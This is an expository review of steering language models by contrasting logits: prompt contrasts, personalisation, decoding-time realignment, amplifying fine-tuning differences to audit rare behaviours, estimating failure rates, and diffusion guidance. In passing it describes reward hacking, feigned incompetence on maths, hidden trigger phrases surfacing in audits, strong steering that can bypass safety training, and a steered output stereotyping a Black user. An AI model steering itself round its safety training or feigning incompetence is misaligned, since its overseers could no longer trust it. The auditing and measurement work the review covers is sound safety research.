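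Without steering, the Qwen models nearly ignored the instruction to act as a weak student. With steering, they followed it much more closely, and most of the change came by α = 1. For the 14B model, raising α from 0 to 1 lowered the weak student's score by 59.5 points and the strong student's by only 2.5. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowered the weak student's score by another 20.5 points and the strong student's by another 14.5.

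The second drop is hard to interpret because a wrong answer from the weak student counts as good acting, whatever caused it. Some of the extra errors may come from damage to the model's arithmetic. Llama's results support this. Between α = 1 and α = 2, its strong student lost 10 points, while its weak student's score did not fall.

In another test, models wrote essays as people of different ages, and a formula based on sentence and word length estimated the school grade of the writing. When Qwen 2.5 32B wrote as a six-year-old, steering at α = 2 lowered the grade from 7.6 to 6.7, still far above the target of 2. When it wrote as an 18-year-old, steering lowered the grade from 15.8 to 12.0, matching the target of 12. But with a more detailed prompt for the same 18-year-old, the writing was already at grade 12.2 without steering, and α = 1 lowered it to 9.0. The method keeps moving the text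 in the direction of the contrast even when the text is already at the right level, so each prompt may need its own strength.

### Refusing off-topic questions

Companies often want a chatbot to handle one subject and decline the rest. OffTopicEval tests this by giving a model a role, such as medical assistant, and asking it legitimate and off-topic questions. Some of the off-topic questions are designed to trick the model into answering.

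Dong and colleagues ran the test with two contrasts, one using the default prompt and the other using an opposed prompt, which described an overly helpful assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. Each cell in the table gives three percentages in this order: without steering, with the default contrast at α = 2, and with the opposed contrast at α = 2. Higher is better in every column.

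| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Trick questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 25.1 / 76.1 | 65.5 / 86.0 / 54.2 | 35.1 / 62.2 / 24.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 88.8 / 75.0 / 92.9 | 33.1 / 59.2 / 46.5 | 44.7 / 67.3 / 35.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 90.4 / 73.1 / 93.6 | 51.9 / 78.6 / 64.6 | 17.7 / 43.2 / 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9 / 43.9 / 97.1 | 17.9 / 80.7 / 55.3 | 1.4 / 30.4 / 3.5 |
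| Olmo 3.1 32B | 80.3 / 61.0 / 93.8 | 50.3 / 77.2 / 54.0 | 13.5 / 29.9 / 12.6 |

The default contrast made all five models refuse off-topic questions more often, but it also made them refuse legitimate questions more often. Llama's acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 98.9% to 43.9%, so as a medical assistant it would fail to accept more than half of the questions it should answer. The paper's text describes acceptance as stable or rising under this contrast, but that description fits the opposed prompt much better.

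An invented example shows how steering can cause so many false refusals. Suppose the reply to a legitimate medical question has a 10% chance of opening with "Sorry" under the medical prompt and a 1% chance under the default. The medical prompt then multiplies the odds of "Sorry" by 11. Steering at α = 1 multiplies them by 11 again, which raises the chance to 55%. At α = 2 it reaches 93%. A model that always picks the most likely token would answer the question without steering and refuse it at either strength.

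The opposed prompt kept acceptance high, at 97.1% for Llama, but steered less strongly. With the opposed prompt, Llama refused 63% of plain off-topic questions at α = 3, about the same as the 61% it refused at α = 1 with the default prompt. This is probably because the opposed prompt has more in common with the wanted prompt, so the contrast between them is smaller and includes less of a general tendency to refuse.

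At those two settings, Llama accepted 96% of legitimate questions with the opposed prompt and 73% with the default. But it refused only 5% of trick questions with the opposed prompt, compared with 15% with the default. Dong and colleagues write that the opposed prompt helps particularly with trick questions, but in their results four of the five models refused fewer trick questions with it than without steering. The opposed prompt therefore better suits a developer who mainly wants to avoid false refusals, but it is unreliable when users are expected to attack the restriction.

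### Does behaviour opposed to training need more strength?

Dong and colleagues propose using a higher α the more a behaviour conflicts with being a helpful, capable and neutral assistant. They suggest 0.5 to 1 for formatting instructions and 1 to 2 for refusals, feigned incompetence and controversial personas.

The arithmetic of steering gives the rule some support. Suppose the usual answer is a million times as likely as the wanted one under the default prompt, but only 10,000 times as likely under the wanted prompt. Changing the prompt has shifted the odds by a factor of 100, so two more such shifts, or α = 2, would make the answers equally likely. If training had favoured the usual answer by only 10,000 to 1, the same shift would require only α = 1. But a more forceful prompt would also reduce the strength needed, so the right α depends on both the prompt and the training.

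The experimental support is weaker than it first appears. All five models followed formatting instructions best at α = 1, but scored highest at α = 2 on a test of adopting personas from short statements about politics, ethics and personality. Garbled text will often fail a formatting check, whereas the persona test measures only how far the model's stated views have moved. Some persona scores in the appendix also exceed the scale's stated maximum of 1, so the exact scores are unreliable.

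The pattern is less consistent in measures that also count a downside of steering. With the default contrast, OffTopicEval's combined score for acceptance and refusal was highest at α = 2 for three models, at α = 1 for Llama, and without steering for the smallest Qwen. In the mathematics test, the strong student's score minus the weak student's measures how well a model plays both roles. This difference was largest at α = 2 for the three Qwen models and at α = 1 for Llama and Olmo.

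The rule is a reasonable first guess, but the researchers tested only five models from three families, most of them at just two non-zero strengths, which isn't enough to establish it. Their advice to start between 0.5 and 1, and go higher only if the model still ignores the prompt, is better supported. By α = 1, strong students had lost little in four of the five models, although false refusals had already increased.

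Two later methods don't rely on one fixed multiple of this contrast. *IHDec* (2026) applies a contrast only when a lower-priority instruction, such as a user's, is influencing the answer more than a higher-priority one. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) adds a second score from a small trained component that estimates how well each likely token fits the system prompt. The combination raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 3.91 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, as graded by a language model.

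### Context Steering: adjusting to the user

The same calculation can control how much an answer is tailored to the user. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's predictions with and without a statement about the user, such as "I am a toddler". Its multiplier, λ, is the same as α here. The statement has no effect at λ = −1 and its usual effect at λ = 0. With the toddler statement, Llama 2 7B Chat explained Newton's second law formally at λ = −1, but at λ = 3 its answer began "WOWZA!" and talked about running around and playing.

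He and colleagues asked 15 participants to each rate how personalised 70 film descriptions were. Each description answered a request such as "I like comedy movies, tell me about Blade Runner 2049", and was generated at a λ from −1 to 3 that the participants couldn't see. The ratings rose with λ, with a rank correlation of 0.67. This is good evidence that the control works over that range, but weak evidence about quality, because the researchers told participants not to worry about whether the descriptions were correct. At λ = 3, the model suggested that Jared Leto's performance in Blade Runner 2049, a serious science fiction film, offered comic relief.

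A separate test of factual accuracy used multiple-choice science questions with added statements such as "Math is not real". Accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3. The researchers also report that steering hardly affects coherence or variety, but they measured these only up to λ = 1. Even in that range, coherence fell slightly for news, science fiction and poetry.

When λ was above about 4 or below about −4, the text often became incoherent. Words ran together, foreign-language fragments appeared, and at λ = 5 an answer about music turned into "texas symphony orchestra Beatlegate cover set beatles logo transparent". He et al. call this a numerical problem, but it would probably happen even without rounding errors, because strong steering favours rare tokens with a large contrast and their formula doesn't exclude them.

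With the statement "I am a white person interested in science", the answer at λ = 3 already contained broken grammar. With "I am a black person interested in science", the answer was fluent but harmful, illustrating Newton's law with a police officer trying to stop the user. At λ = 0 and below, both users got ordinary explanations. Amplifying what a model associates with a group also amplifies its stereotypes.

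To steer models towards fairness, He et al. added the statement that all people should be treated equally and raised λ. On questions with too little information to answer, two models became more accurate and mostly less biased, but accuracy fell on questions that contained the answer. The models may have started to answer that they couldn't tell too often, much as the steered chatbots refused too often.

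Because the contrasts add up, using two statements together can also break the text at strengths that are safe for either one alone. In an example about a work deadline, one statement favoured an evening with family and the other favoured staying late. With each contrast at twice its normal weight, either statement alone gave fluent advice, but together they produced a sentence about wanting to "endure families critical projects".

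Values of λ between −1 and 0 weaken a statement's effect without removing it. In one task, the model saw a user's past tweets and had to paraphrase a new one in the same style. Overlap with the user's real wording was 0.40 without the tweets, 0.39 with them at normal strength and 0.42 at λ = −0.5. The differences are small, but they suggest that a long, mostly irrelevant context can work better at partial strength.

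Negative values of λ did not reliably produce the opposite of a statement. Steering away from "I am weak in STEM" at λ = −3 gave a standard textbook explanation, not one for an expert. He et al. note that the statement has many opposites, including being average at science or good at art. Describing the wanted behaviour is therefore safer than reversing a description of the unwanted one.

### Expert and anti-expert prompts in one model

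DExperts avoids this problem by using an expert as well as an anti-expert, and prompts can serve as both. In *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Trache (2026) tried to match each user's tolerance for harsh language by running Llama 3.1 8B three times per token, once normally, once with a prompt describing a respectful assistant, and once with a prompt describing a hostile one. Trache scored the steered answers and answers that real users had accepted on six Perspective categories, such as insult and threat, and measured the average difference.

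At α = 2.2, the two prompts together reduced this difference by 12.7%, compared with 9.6% for the hostile prompt alone. Accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 70.6% to 70.2% with both prompts and to 68.5% with only the hostile one. Similarly, removing the expert from DExperts made the steering less effective and the text worse.

An example from the thesis suggests why. A user asked why fat people are so lazy. When the model had only the hostile prompt to steer away from, it called the idea a possible stereotype but listed reasons it might be true. With both prompts, it answered cautiously that people have their own reasons for being active or inactive.

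The size of the improvement is doubtful. At α = 0.25, both methods made the match worse, by 15.3% and 8.7%. Trache suggests that the steering was too weak to overcome the model's habits, but this would explain a lack of improvement, not a decline. Such weak steering should leave the answers almost unchanged on average. If chance or some difference in the setup can produce a 15% change at α = 0.25, it could also produce much of the 12.7% improvement at α = 2.2.

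In the companion thesis *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, Coroi (2026) pursued the same aim with a toxicity classifier instead of prompts. Coroi chose a strength of 30,000, which is large because the method multiplies it by very small scores, so it isn't comparable to an α of 2. Above 45,000, average perplexity stayed low, but some individual answers exceeded 110, compared with an unsteered average of about 2, so a low average can hide a few nonsensical answers.

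### Why closed models are mostly out of reach

All of these methods need the model's scores for possible next tokens, computed two or three times at each step. Dong and colleagues therefore tested only open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers. Users can't calculate the contrast through a service that returns only finished text.

He and colleagues say their method also works through services that return log probabilities. These services may return them for only the few most likely tokens, as OpenAI's did in the proxy-tuning experiment. If a token appears in the list for one prompt but not the other, the user can't calculate its contrast. The service must also let the user choose each token and continue from there. With two prompts, a 300-token answer would then take 600 requests instead of the usual one.

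The company that runs a closed model has the full logits, so it could offer α as a setting and limit its range. Nobody can impose such a limit on an open-weight model, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that people could use strong steering to get around safety training. They argue that the method only amplifies what a prompt already asks for, and that content filters still work. The first argument is not very reassuring, because the method is designed to make models do what their training leads them to resist.

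## Steering with a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning leaves a developer with two saved versions, or *checkpoints*, of one model: the model before the training and the model after it. Proxy-tuning adds the difference between two such checkpoints' logits to a larger model. Developers can also apply it to the checkpoints themselves:

z_before + λ(z_after − z_before)

At λ = 0 this gives the earlier checkpoint, and at λ = 1 the later one. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate, as if the training had been milder. Values outside that range extrapolate: those above 1 exaggerate the effect of the training, and those below 0 move the model in the opposite direction. Some researchers measure strength from the earlier checkpoint and others from the later one, so an α of 1 in one paper may be an α of 0 or −1 in another.

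### Choosing the strength of alignment afterwards

Developers of chatbots commonly use *alignment training*, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. A model that pursues the reward too hard can learn to score well with bad text, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The training therefore penalises distance from the *reference model*, the checkpoint before this stage, and maximises

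average reward − β · KL(model‖reference)

A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small β lets it chase the reward. Developers usually find a good value by repeating the training with several. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proposed a way to try other values after a single training run. (They are a different team from the one behind DExperts.) Their method, DeRa, depends on the form of the ideal training result. Let r(y) be the reward for a complete answer y, and define

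P_β(y) = P_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Expanding the KL divergence shows that for any model Q,

average reward − β · KL(Q‖P_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(Q‖P_β)

The first term on the right is the same for every Q. The second is never positive and reaches zero when Q equals P_β, so P_β is the best possible result of the training. Dividing β by λ multiplies r(y)/β by λ. Apart from a constant, r(y)/β is the logarithm of P_β(y)/P_ref(y), so

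P_β/λ(y) ∝ P_ref(y) · [P_β(y)/P_ref(y)]^λ = P_ref(y)^(1−λ) · P_β(y)^λ

The result is a *geometric mixture* of the two checkpoints, meaning a weighted average of their log-probabilities, converted back to probabilities that sum to 1. The reward cancels out, so the user doesn't need to know it. Setting λ = 2 imitates training with half the penalty, and λ = 0.5 with double.

Suppose a model can only refuse a request or comply with it, and alignment training raised the chance of refusal from 20% to 80%. The odds of refusal rose from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. Doubling the penalty would have raised the odds by a factor of 4, giving a 50% chance of refusal. Halving it would have raised them by a factor of 256, giving a 98.5% chance.

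This result concerns whole answers, but DeRa applies the formula one token at a time, so the normaliser at each step causes the error described earlier. At λ = 0 and λ = 1, every normaliser equals 1 and DeRa exactly reproduces one of the checkpoints. For λ between 0 and 1, the normaliser is below 1 wherever the checkpoints disagree. For λ above 1, it exceeds 1 there and grows with λ, so we should expect the approximation to get worse as λ increases. Real training also only approximates the ideal result, and a large λ amplifies the training errors along with everything else the model learned.

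### What happened as λ rose

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training separate models at several penalties and comparing them with DeRa. In one test, models summarised Reddit posts at λ from 0.5 to 10, and a larger model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa and the retrained models had similar win rates even at high λ, and both sets of results showed that the original penalty was too strong.

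DeRa did less well on a second measure, how often a model gave a higher average log-probability to the summary that people preferred. Its results were close to those of the retrained models at low λ but diverged as λ increased, and according to the paper's appendix, DeRa is not a good approximation above λ = 1. Two models can win equally often while their probabilities differ, so DeRa is probably better at finding a promising penalty than at predicting exactly how a retrained model will behave.

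Some of the damage at high λ comes from the reward, not the steering. In a toy task, the reward depended only on whether a summary's length was between 40 and 50. As λ rose, summaries from both DeRa and the retrained models earned a higher reward but got worse.

Other examples look more like damage from steering. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot, how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 it gave instructions. At λ = 1/6 it declined to condone crime and then offered a general overview, and at λ = 1 it firmly advised against the idea. At λ = 10 the warning was stricter still, but words ran together, as in "voucreate" and "Intentionaluse". (The figure labels this answer λ = 10, although the text lists 5 and 100 as the highest values.)

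In another example, PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments about student debt into prose without adding any. At λ = 0.011 it added a point about low-income borrowers, and at λ = 2 it kept to the list. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. Liu and colleagues call the copying reward hacking, because it is a safe way to satisfy a reward for adding nothing. The stray characters don't help satisfy that reward, and are more likely to be rare tokens of the kind strong steering favours.

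The most useful setting found for Zephyr was a λ below 1. When λ was varied from 0 to 2, the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was near its maximum at λ = 1 and almost as high at 0.5. A new model was then trained with the penalty corresponding to λ = 0.5, which is twice the original.

| Zephyr-7B | Misleading questions (%) | Arithmetic word problems (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
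| Before alignment training | 43.6 | 36.5 | 59.8 |
| Original alignment training | 57.5 | 12.7 | 59.2 |
| Retrained with double the penalty | 54.7 | 30.0 | 61.6 |

The original training had reduced the model's arithmetic score by about two thirds. The retrained model recovered most of that loss, kept most of the gain on misleading questions, and scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with the original's 7.37. DeRa doubles the time and memory needed for every answer, so it makes sense to use it to choose a penalty and then retrain once. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same idea to an image diffusion model.

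### Exaggerating a fine-tune to find its side effects

Extrapolation can also help developers find out what a round of training did to a model. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath start from the later checkpoint and exaggerate the change:

z_after + α(z_after − z_before)

Here α = λ − 1. A side effect that almost never appears in normal use may become common enough to notice in a few dozen answers. They tested the method, now usually called *logit-diff amplification*, on three kinds of behaviour.

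| Behaviour | α | Rate without amplification | Rate with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful personal advice from a model trained on 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a request for something hurtful, 5% of the way through training | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A hidden phrase appearing without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the first case, the fine-tuning data were mostly sound medical advice, but the model sometimes gave harmful answers about unrelated subjects, such as a user's marriage. A separate language model judged the answers, and some that it labelled harmful look mild, such as one that suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving him. The absolute rates of harmful answers may therefore be too high, although the same judge labelled both sets of answers.

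An α of 20 is less extreme than it sounds because the two checkpoints in that case were very close together. If the logits had changed at a steady rate throughout training, amplifying the first 5% of the change 21 times would give 105% of it, or roughly the finished model. The amplified model complied with the request 1 time in 25 and the finished model 1 time in 100, so amplification correctly indicated the change but overestimated its size. Goodfire recommends reducing α as training proceeds and the difference between checkpoints grows, because too high a value makes the answers incoherent.

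That limit matters most for faint side effects. Suppose fine-tuning tripled the odds of a telltale word, but the word is still a million times less likely than the usual one. Steering would need an α of about 12.6 to make the two equally likely, and at that strength other words with larger contrasts might be more likely than both. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and avoids the problem by not generating text. It runs both checkpoints on ordinary web text and finds the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most often.

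Developers have nonetheless adopted amplification for audits. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists it among the methods used to investigate how that model changed during training, and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes another method that amplifies the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. Contrasts between checkpoints can also weaken a model's safety training.

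### From an amplified rate to the real one

Amplification shows that a behaviour exists, but Goodfire warns that it overestimates how often the behaviour occurs. A developer who has trained a model to avoid some failure also wants to know how rare the failure has become. Reichherzer and colleagues designed ALE ("Amplify, Locate, Estimate") to estimate that rate. In the process, they measured in unusual detail how a behaviour responds to steering strength.

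Their main example is Qwen3-8B, an open model, which they fine-tuned to write secure code for comparing two secret tokens. A secure comparison takes the same time whatever the tokens contain. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test instead, because the running time of that test can leak information. Neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one typically fails in 2,000 attempts, so measuring their failure rates directly took several hundred thousand.

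On ALE's scale, α = 0 is the original model, α = −1 is the fine-tuned one, and failures become more common as α increases. Reichherzer and colleagues measured the failure rate at α = 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 and plotted its logarithm against α. The four points lay close to a straight line. Extending the line back to 0 and −1 gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of both directly measured rates and took 87 times fewer attempts than measuring them directly. At higher values of α the curve levelled off, since a rate cannot exceed 100%.

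ALE needs only one point on this line, because the failures collected there also determine its slope. Let H be the set of completions that count as failures. The failure rate is the sum of their probabilities:

P(α) = Σ P_α(y), over all y in H

Differentiating the logarithm of this sum gives

slope of log P(α) = Σ [P_α(y)/P(α)] · [slope of log P_α(y)], over all y in H

The first bracket is the probability of completion y given that a failure has occurred. The second is called the completion's *score*, G(y). The slope of the log failure rate is therefore the average score of the failures, which anyone can estimate by generating a batch at one strength and averaging over those that fail. The score itself is a sum over tokens. Each token contributes its contrast minus the current mean contrast, the same expression that decided earlier whether a token gains or loses probability:

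G(y) = Σₜ (dₜ − mean of d at step t)

Generating the text already requires the predictions of both checkpoints, so the scores need no further runs of the models. With the rate and slope at some strength α*, the estimate for any other strength α is

P(α) ≈ P(α*) · exp[(α − α*) · slope]

In the secure-code example, 124 of 1,024 completions (12%) failed at α* = 4.5. If their average score were 2 (an invented figure), the estimate would be 0.12 · exp(−9), or about 1 in 67,000, for the original model and about 1 in 500,000 for the fine-tuned model. If the score were 2.1 instead, the estimates would fall by factors of about 1.6 and 1.7. The second factor is larger because an error in the slope has more effect over a longer extrapolation.

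### Why the line is straight and then bends

The probabilities of all completions must always add up to 1, so the average score of failures and successes together is zero. Writing G_fail and G_ok for the average scores of the two groups, we get

slope of log P(α) = (1 − P(α)) · (G_fail − G_ok)

If the gap between the groups stays constant, the slope hardly changes while failures are rare. It is 10% below its initial value when 10% of completions fail, 50% below when half fail, and zero when all fail. Reichherzer and colleagues observed this pattern of a nearly straight stretch followed by saturation.

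Nothing guarantees that the gap will stay constant, however. Differentiating once more gives the exact curvature:

curvature of log P(α) = (variance of G among failures) − (average over failures of Σₜ Var(d) at step t)

The line is straight where these two quantities balance and can bend either way elsewhere. ALE can estimate the curvature at the strength where it samples, but not at every strength between that one and the target.

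### KL divergence as a common unit

The straight stretch falls at different values of α for different fine-tunes, because their contrasts differ in size. Reichherzer and colleagues compared six *adapters*, small sets of weights added to a model by fine-tuning, on the same base model, prompt and failure. Three came from successive stages of training towards secure code and three from training towards the failure. The six curves of failure rate against α were far apart. Adapters from later stages of training reached the same failure rate with less steering, and training towards the failure produced a larger contrast than equally long training against it.

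The six failure-rate curves roughly coincided when plotted against KL divergence from the base model, even though the rates varied by a factor of about 10,000. This is the best evidence so far that KL divergence can serve as a common unit of steering strength.

Part of the agreement follows from the definition of KL divergence. If q is the failure rate of the base model, the divergence splits into

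KL = P · log(P/q) + (1 − P) · log[(1 − P)/(1 − q)] + changes within each group

The last term measures how much steering changes the mix of completions within failures and within successes. When it is small, the divergence depends only on P and q, and all six adapters had the same q. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, for example, raising the failure rate to 1% would produce a divergence of about 0.06, to 10% about 0.8, and to 100% about 11.5.

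The completions in this test were single expressions of at most 48 tokens, so steering had little else to change. A friendlier tone can alter every sentence of a long answer, so two methods could have the same divergence while producing different amounts of friendliness. KL divergence is still a better basis for comparison than α, but testing six closely related adapters can't show that it works for every attribute.

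ALE uses the divergence to choose which strength to sample at. Measuring a failure rate requires judging each completion, but the divergence comes directly from the models' probabilities, so ALE can scan many strengths without judging any text. It converts the divergence at each strength into a rough failure rate and samples at the upper end of the last straight stretch. In the secure-code example, ALE chose 4.5, the highest of the four strengths the researchers had picked by eye.

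### How accurate the estimates are

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates that they had also measured directly, 29 for short expressions and 12 for whole functions. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. ALE evaluated 1,024 completions at each strength it selected, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

The main alternative is *importance sampling*, which also collects failures where they are common but reweights each one by how likely the target model would be to write it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies this to deliberately unsafe versions of a model, and reports matching direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The table gives the factor by which a typical estimate was off and the factor by which the estimates varied. A perfect method would score 1 in every column.

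| Method | Expressions, typical error | Expressions, scatter | Functions, typical error | Functions, scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE's line | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 |
| Reweighting ALE's sample | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| Reweighting a separately chosen sample | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 |

Reweighting works well for short expressions, which can fail in only one way. A function can fail in several ways, and steering may make one of them common while leaving the others rare. Reweighting then misses most of the real failures, and on one function its estimate of the failure rate was almost 80 times too low. ALE's line came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual rate on the same function.

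Some of ALE's successes may be luck, though. For one function that reads a configuration file, the fine-tuned model's real failures all came from an error the program didn't catch. None of those failing programs appeared in the amplified sample, yet the estimate was only 14% too low. Slightly later in the same training, the real failures were of the same kind, but the estimate was too low by a factor of eight.

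Saturation is the more predictable danger. In a separate test on 35 of the failure rates for short expressions, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the sampling point away from the strength that ALE had selected. At a strength two units lower, they got estimates for 31 of the rates, 29 of them accurate to within a factor of three. At a strength one unit higher, they got estimates for all 35, but only 6 were that accurate. The higher strength produced more failures, but the estimates were worse because the slope had already begun to flatten.

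On one function, ALE chose a strength at which 68% of completions failed, and the line would have overestimated the two real rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of the sample fails, so this case isn't among the 41. The researchers added that rule after measuring one of the real rates for this function, so a new set of tasks would be a fairer test. The 41 also include only failures that the direct measurement found at least five times.

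All of this evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method also needs the full token probabilities of both checkpoints. Within those limits, ALE describes a response curve more exactly than the earlier sweeps of sentiment or toxicity, because it predicts the slope from the text and then checks the prediction against actual rates.

### A test on proteins

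The same arithmetic works on any sequence that a model writes one token at a time. *Protein language models* write proteins as chains of amino acids. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one such model, ProGen2, on proteins from four groups of animals. Many natural proteins in these groups are toxins, and a classifier labelled 10% to 65% of the fine-tuned models' proteins as toxic, compared with almost none of the original model's. The researchers then used the rule for DExperts without an expert to steer each model away from a version trained further on toxins.

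The table shows the strength that gave the lowest predicted toxicity in each group. Foldability is a second model's confidence, from 0 to 100, that the chain would fold into a stable shape.

| Animal group | Best α | Fall in share predicted toxic (percentage points) | Change in average foldability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthropods | 1.0 | 8.0 | +1.59 |
| Gastropods | 1.0 | 29.9 | +0.10 |
| Lizards, snakes and relatives | 0.8 | 13.5 | −6.95 |
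| Arachnids | 0.7 | 11.0 | −1.55 |

Predicted toxicity fell below the unsteered level in every group, but the effect on protein quality varied. For lizards and snakes, foldability was already falling at moderate strengths and kept falling as α rose, while for gastropods it hardly changed. A second measure of quality, the statistical distance from natural proteins, improved slightly for lizards and snakes, though.

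Activation steering did worse. It lowered predicted toxicity whether it added the direction associated with toxicity to the model's hidden states or removed it, although the two should have had opposite effects. Quality also fell in both cases, so Fernández Burda and colleagues concluded that activation steering was disrupting the proteins generally.

The results for steering by logits also need some caution, because nobody made the proteins in a laboratory and the toxicity figures depend entirely on the classifier. The researchers also scored toxicity for only the 200 of every 300 proteins with the lowest perplexity under the original model. This keeps nonsense sequences from counting as successes, but it also leaves out the sequences that strong steering was most likely to have damaged.

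## Guidance in language models that generate by denoising

All the text models discussed so far write from left to right. *Diffusion language models* start with a whole passage of noise and turn it into text over many steps, much as image generators do. Guidance works on them too, but large guidance scales cause some problems that left-to-right models don't have.

### Many passes over the whole text

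A *masked* diffusion model starts with a row of blanks. On each pass it predicts a token for every blank from the tokens already visible, then fills in some of them, which it normally never changes again. A *continuous* diffusion model starts with random numbers at every position. On each pass it estimates the finished text and moves the numbers part of the way towards that estimate. In one common version, the estimate is a probability for every token at every position, and the model finally picks the most probable token at each position.

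Both kinds can choose several tokens in one pass, which saves time, but a masked model chooses each one independently of the others. *Flow Map Language Models* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned "new york" and "san diego" but writes "new diego" when it fills both blanks together.

In a masked model, guidance combines logits at each blank, as it does in a left-to-right model:

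z_prompt + α(z_prompt − z_none)

Here α = 0 means no guidance. In a continuous model, guidance combines the estimates themselves, without taking logarithms:

x_none + γ(x_prompt − x_none)

Here γ = 1 means no guidance, and γ = 1 + α as before. In papers on masked models, w can stand for either α or γ.

### What theory proves about large scales

*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) derives the exact effect of guidance on texts of one or two tokens, assuming a perfect model and no numerical error. For a single token, the guided model samples from exactly the distribution that guidance is meant to produce. If the training data mix several classes of text, raising α moves probability from tokens the wanted class shares with other classes to tokens found only in that class. As α grows without limit, only the unique tokens remain, in their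 original proportions. If the classes have no tokens in common, guidance has no effect at any strength.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "the" and "penalty". Half of the training text is about football, and "penalty" appears only in that half, where it makes up 10% of the tokens. Guidance towards football raises its probability to 19% at α = 1, 82% at α = 5 and 99.5% at α = 10. Real text depends on words that every topic shares, such as articles and prepositions, so suppressing them may be one reason why strong guidance damages grammar.

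Guidance also changes how quickly the model fills the blanks. Let s be the chance that an unguided model has not yet filled a given blank. He and colleagues show that, for a one-token text, guidance changes this chance to

s^Z, where Z = Σₓ P(x|class)^(1+α) / P(x)^α

Z is the normaliser of the guided distribution. It equals 1 without guidance and grows roughly exponentially with α when α is large. In the football example, Z is 3.9 at α = 5, so when an unguided model would have a 50% chance of still having a blank, the guided model has a 7% chance. At α = 10, Z is about 103 and the chance is practically zero. Because Z is an exponent and also grows exponentially, the distance from the final distribution shrinks double-exponentially as α rises. He et al. prove this for texts of one and two tokens.

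Filling blanks faster can be a problem because the software works in a limited number of passes. If the model fills most blanks in the first few, it chooses many tokens without seeing the others. Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, consider this speed-up an unintended flaw in existing methods. Their one-line fix makes the guided probabilities sum to 1 before using them to calculate how fast to fill blanks. The guidance strength then affects which token goes into a blank but not when. They report that the change gave sharper images and made the results less sensitive to guidance strength.

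With two tokens, guidance is no longer guaranteed to sample from the intended distribution, for the same reason as in left-to-right text. In a masked model, the error also depends on the order in which the model fills the positions. In the earlier example with A or B followed by x or y, the text should begin with A 62% of the time, but left-to-right steering gives 50%. Filling the second position first gives 65%, because x and A tend to occur together under the prompt. The proofs cover at most two tokens, so they show how guidance goes wrong but can't be used to predict the strength at which a paragraph will fail.

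### Weak guidance helps fluency and strong guidance harms it

Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, measured the effect on LLaDA, a masked model with 8 billion parameters. They used 13 types of constraint, such as including certain keywords, avoiding commas or expressing a given sentiment, with 200 prompts for each. The model wrote 24 answers per prompt at each of nine strengths from 0 to 4. Every answer had 64 tokens and took 64 passes, so the model never had to choose two tokens at once.

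They measured fluency on seven of the 13 constraints, using GPT-2's perplexity on a separate set of answers. Each table cell gives the perplexity, then the percentage of answers that met the constraint.

| Constraint | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three keywords | 43 / 69 | 32 / 86 | 37 / 77 | 45 / 84 | 124 / 77 |
| Ten keywords | 40 / 38 | 32 / 64 | 37 / 69 | 51 / 73 | 128 / 63 |
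| Length | 255 / 33 | 121 / 88 | 125 / 79 | 257 / 81 | 1,364 / 57 |
| Sentiment | 84 / 59 | 31 / 67 | 36 / 65 | 53 / 64 | 132 / 58 |
| Several constraints at once | 75 / 60 | 35 / 80 | 40 / 84 | 55 / 87 | 130 / 79 |

Perplexity was lowest at α = 0.5 on all seven constraints, so weak guidance made the text more fluent than no guidance did. For sentiment, perplexity fell from 84 to 31. The film example showed the same initial dip. But repetition also lowers perplexity, so it may account for some of the apparent improvement.

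At α = 4, perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum. Success had also fallen from its peak on nearly all 13 constraints, though on most it was still higher than without guidance. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to answers that overshoot the constraint. For example, a reply that was asked to be brief might be too short. The main exception was avoiding commas, where success rose from 49% without guidance to 89% at α = 3.5, probably because an answer can't easily overshoot a ban.

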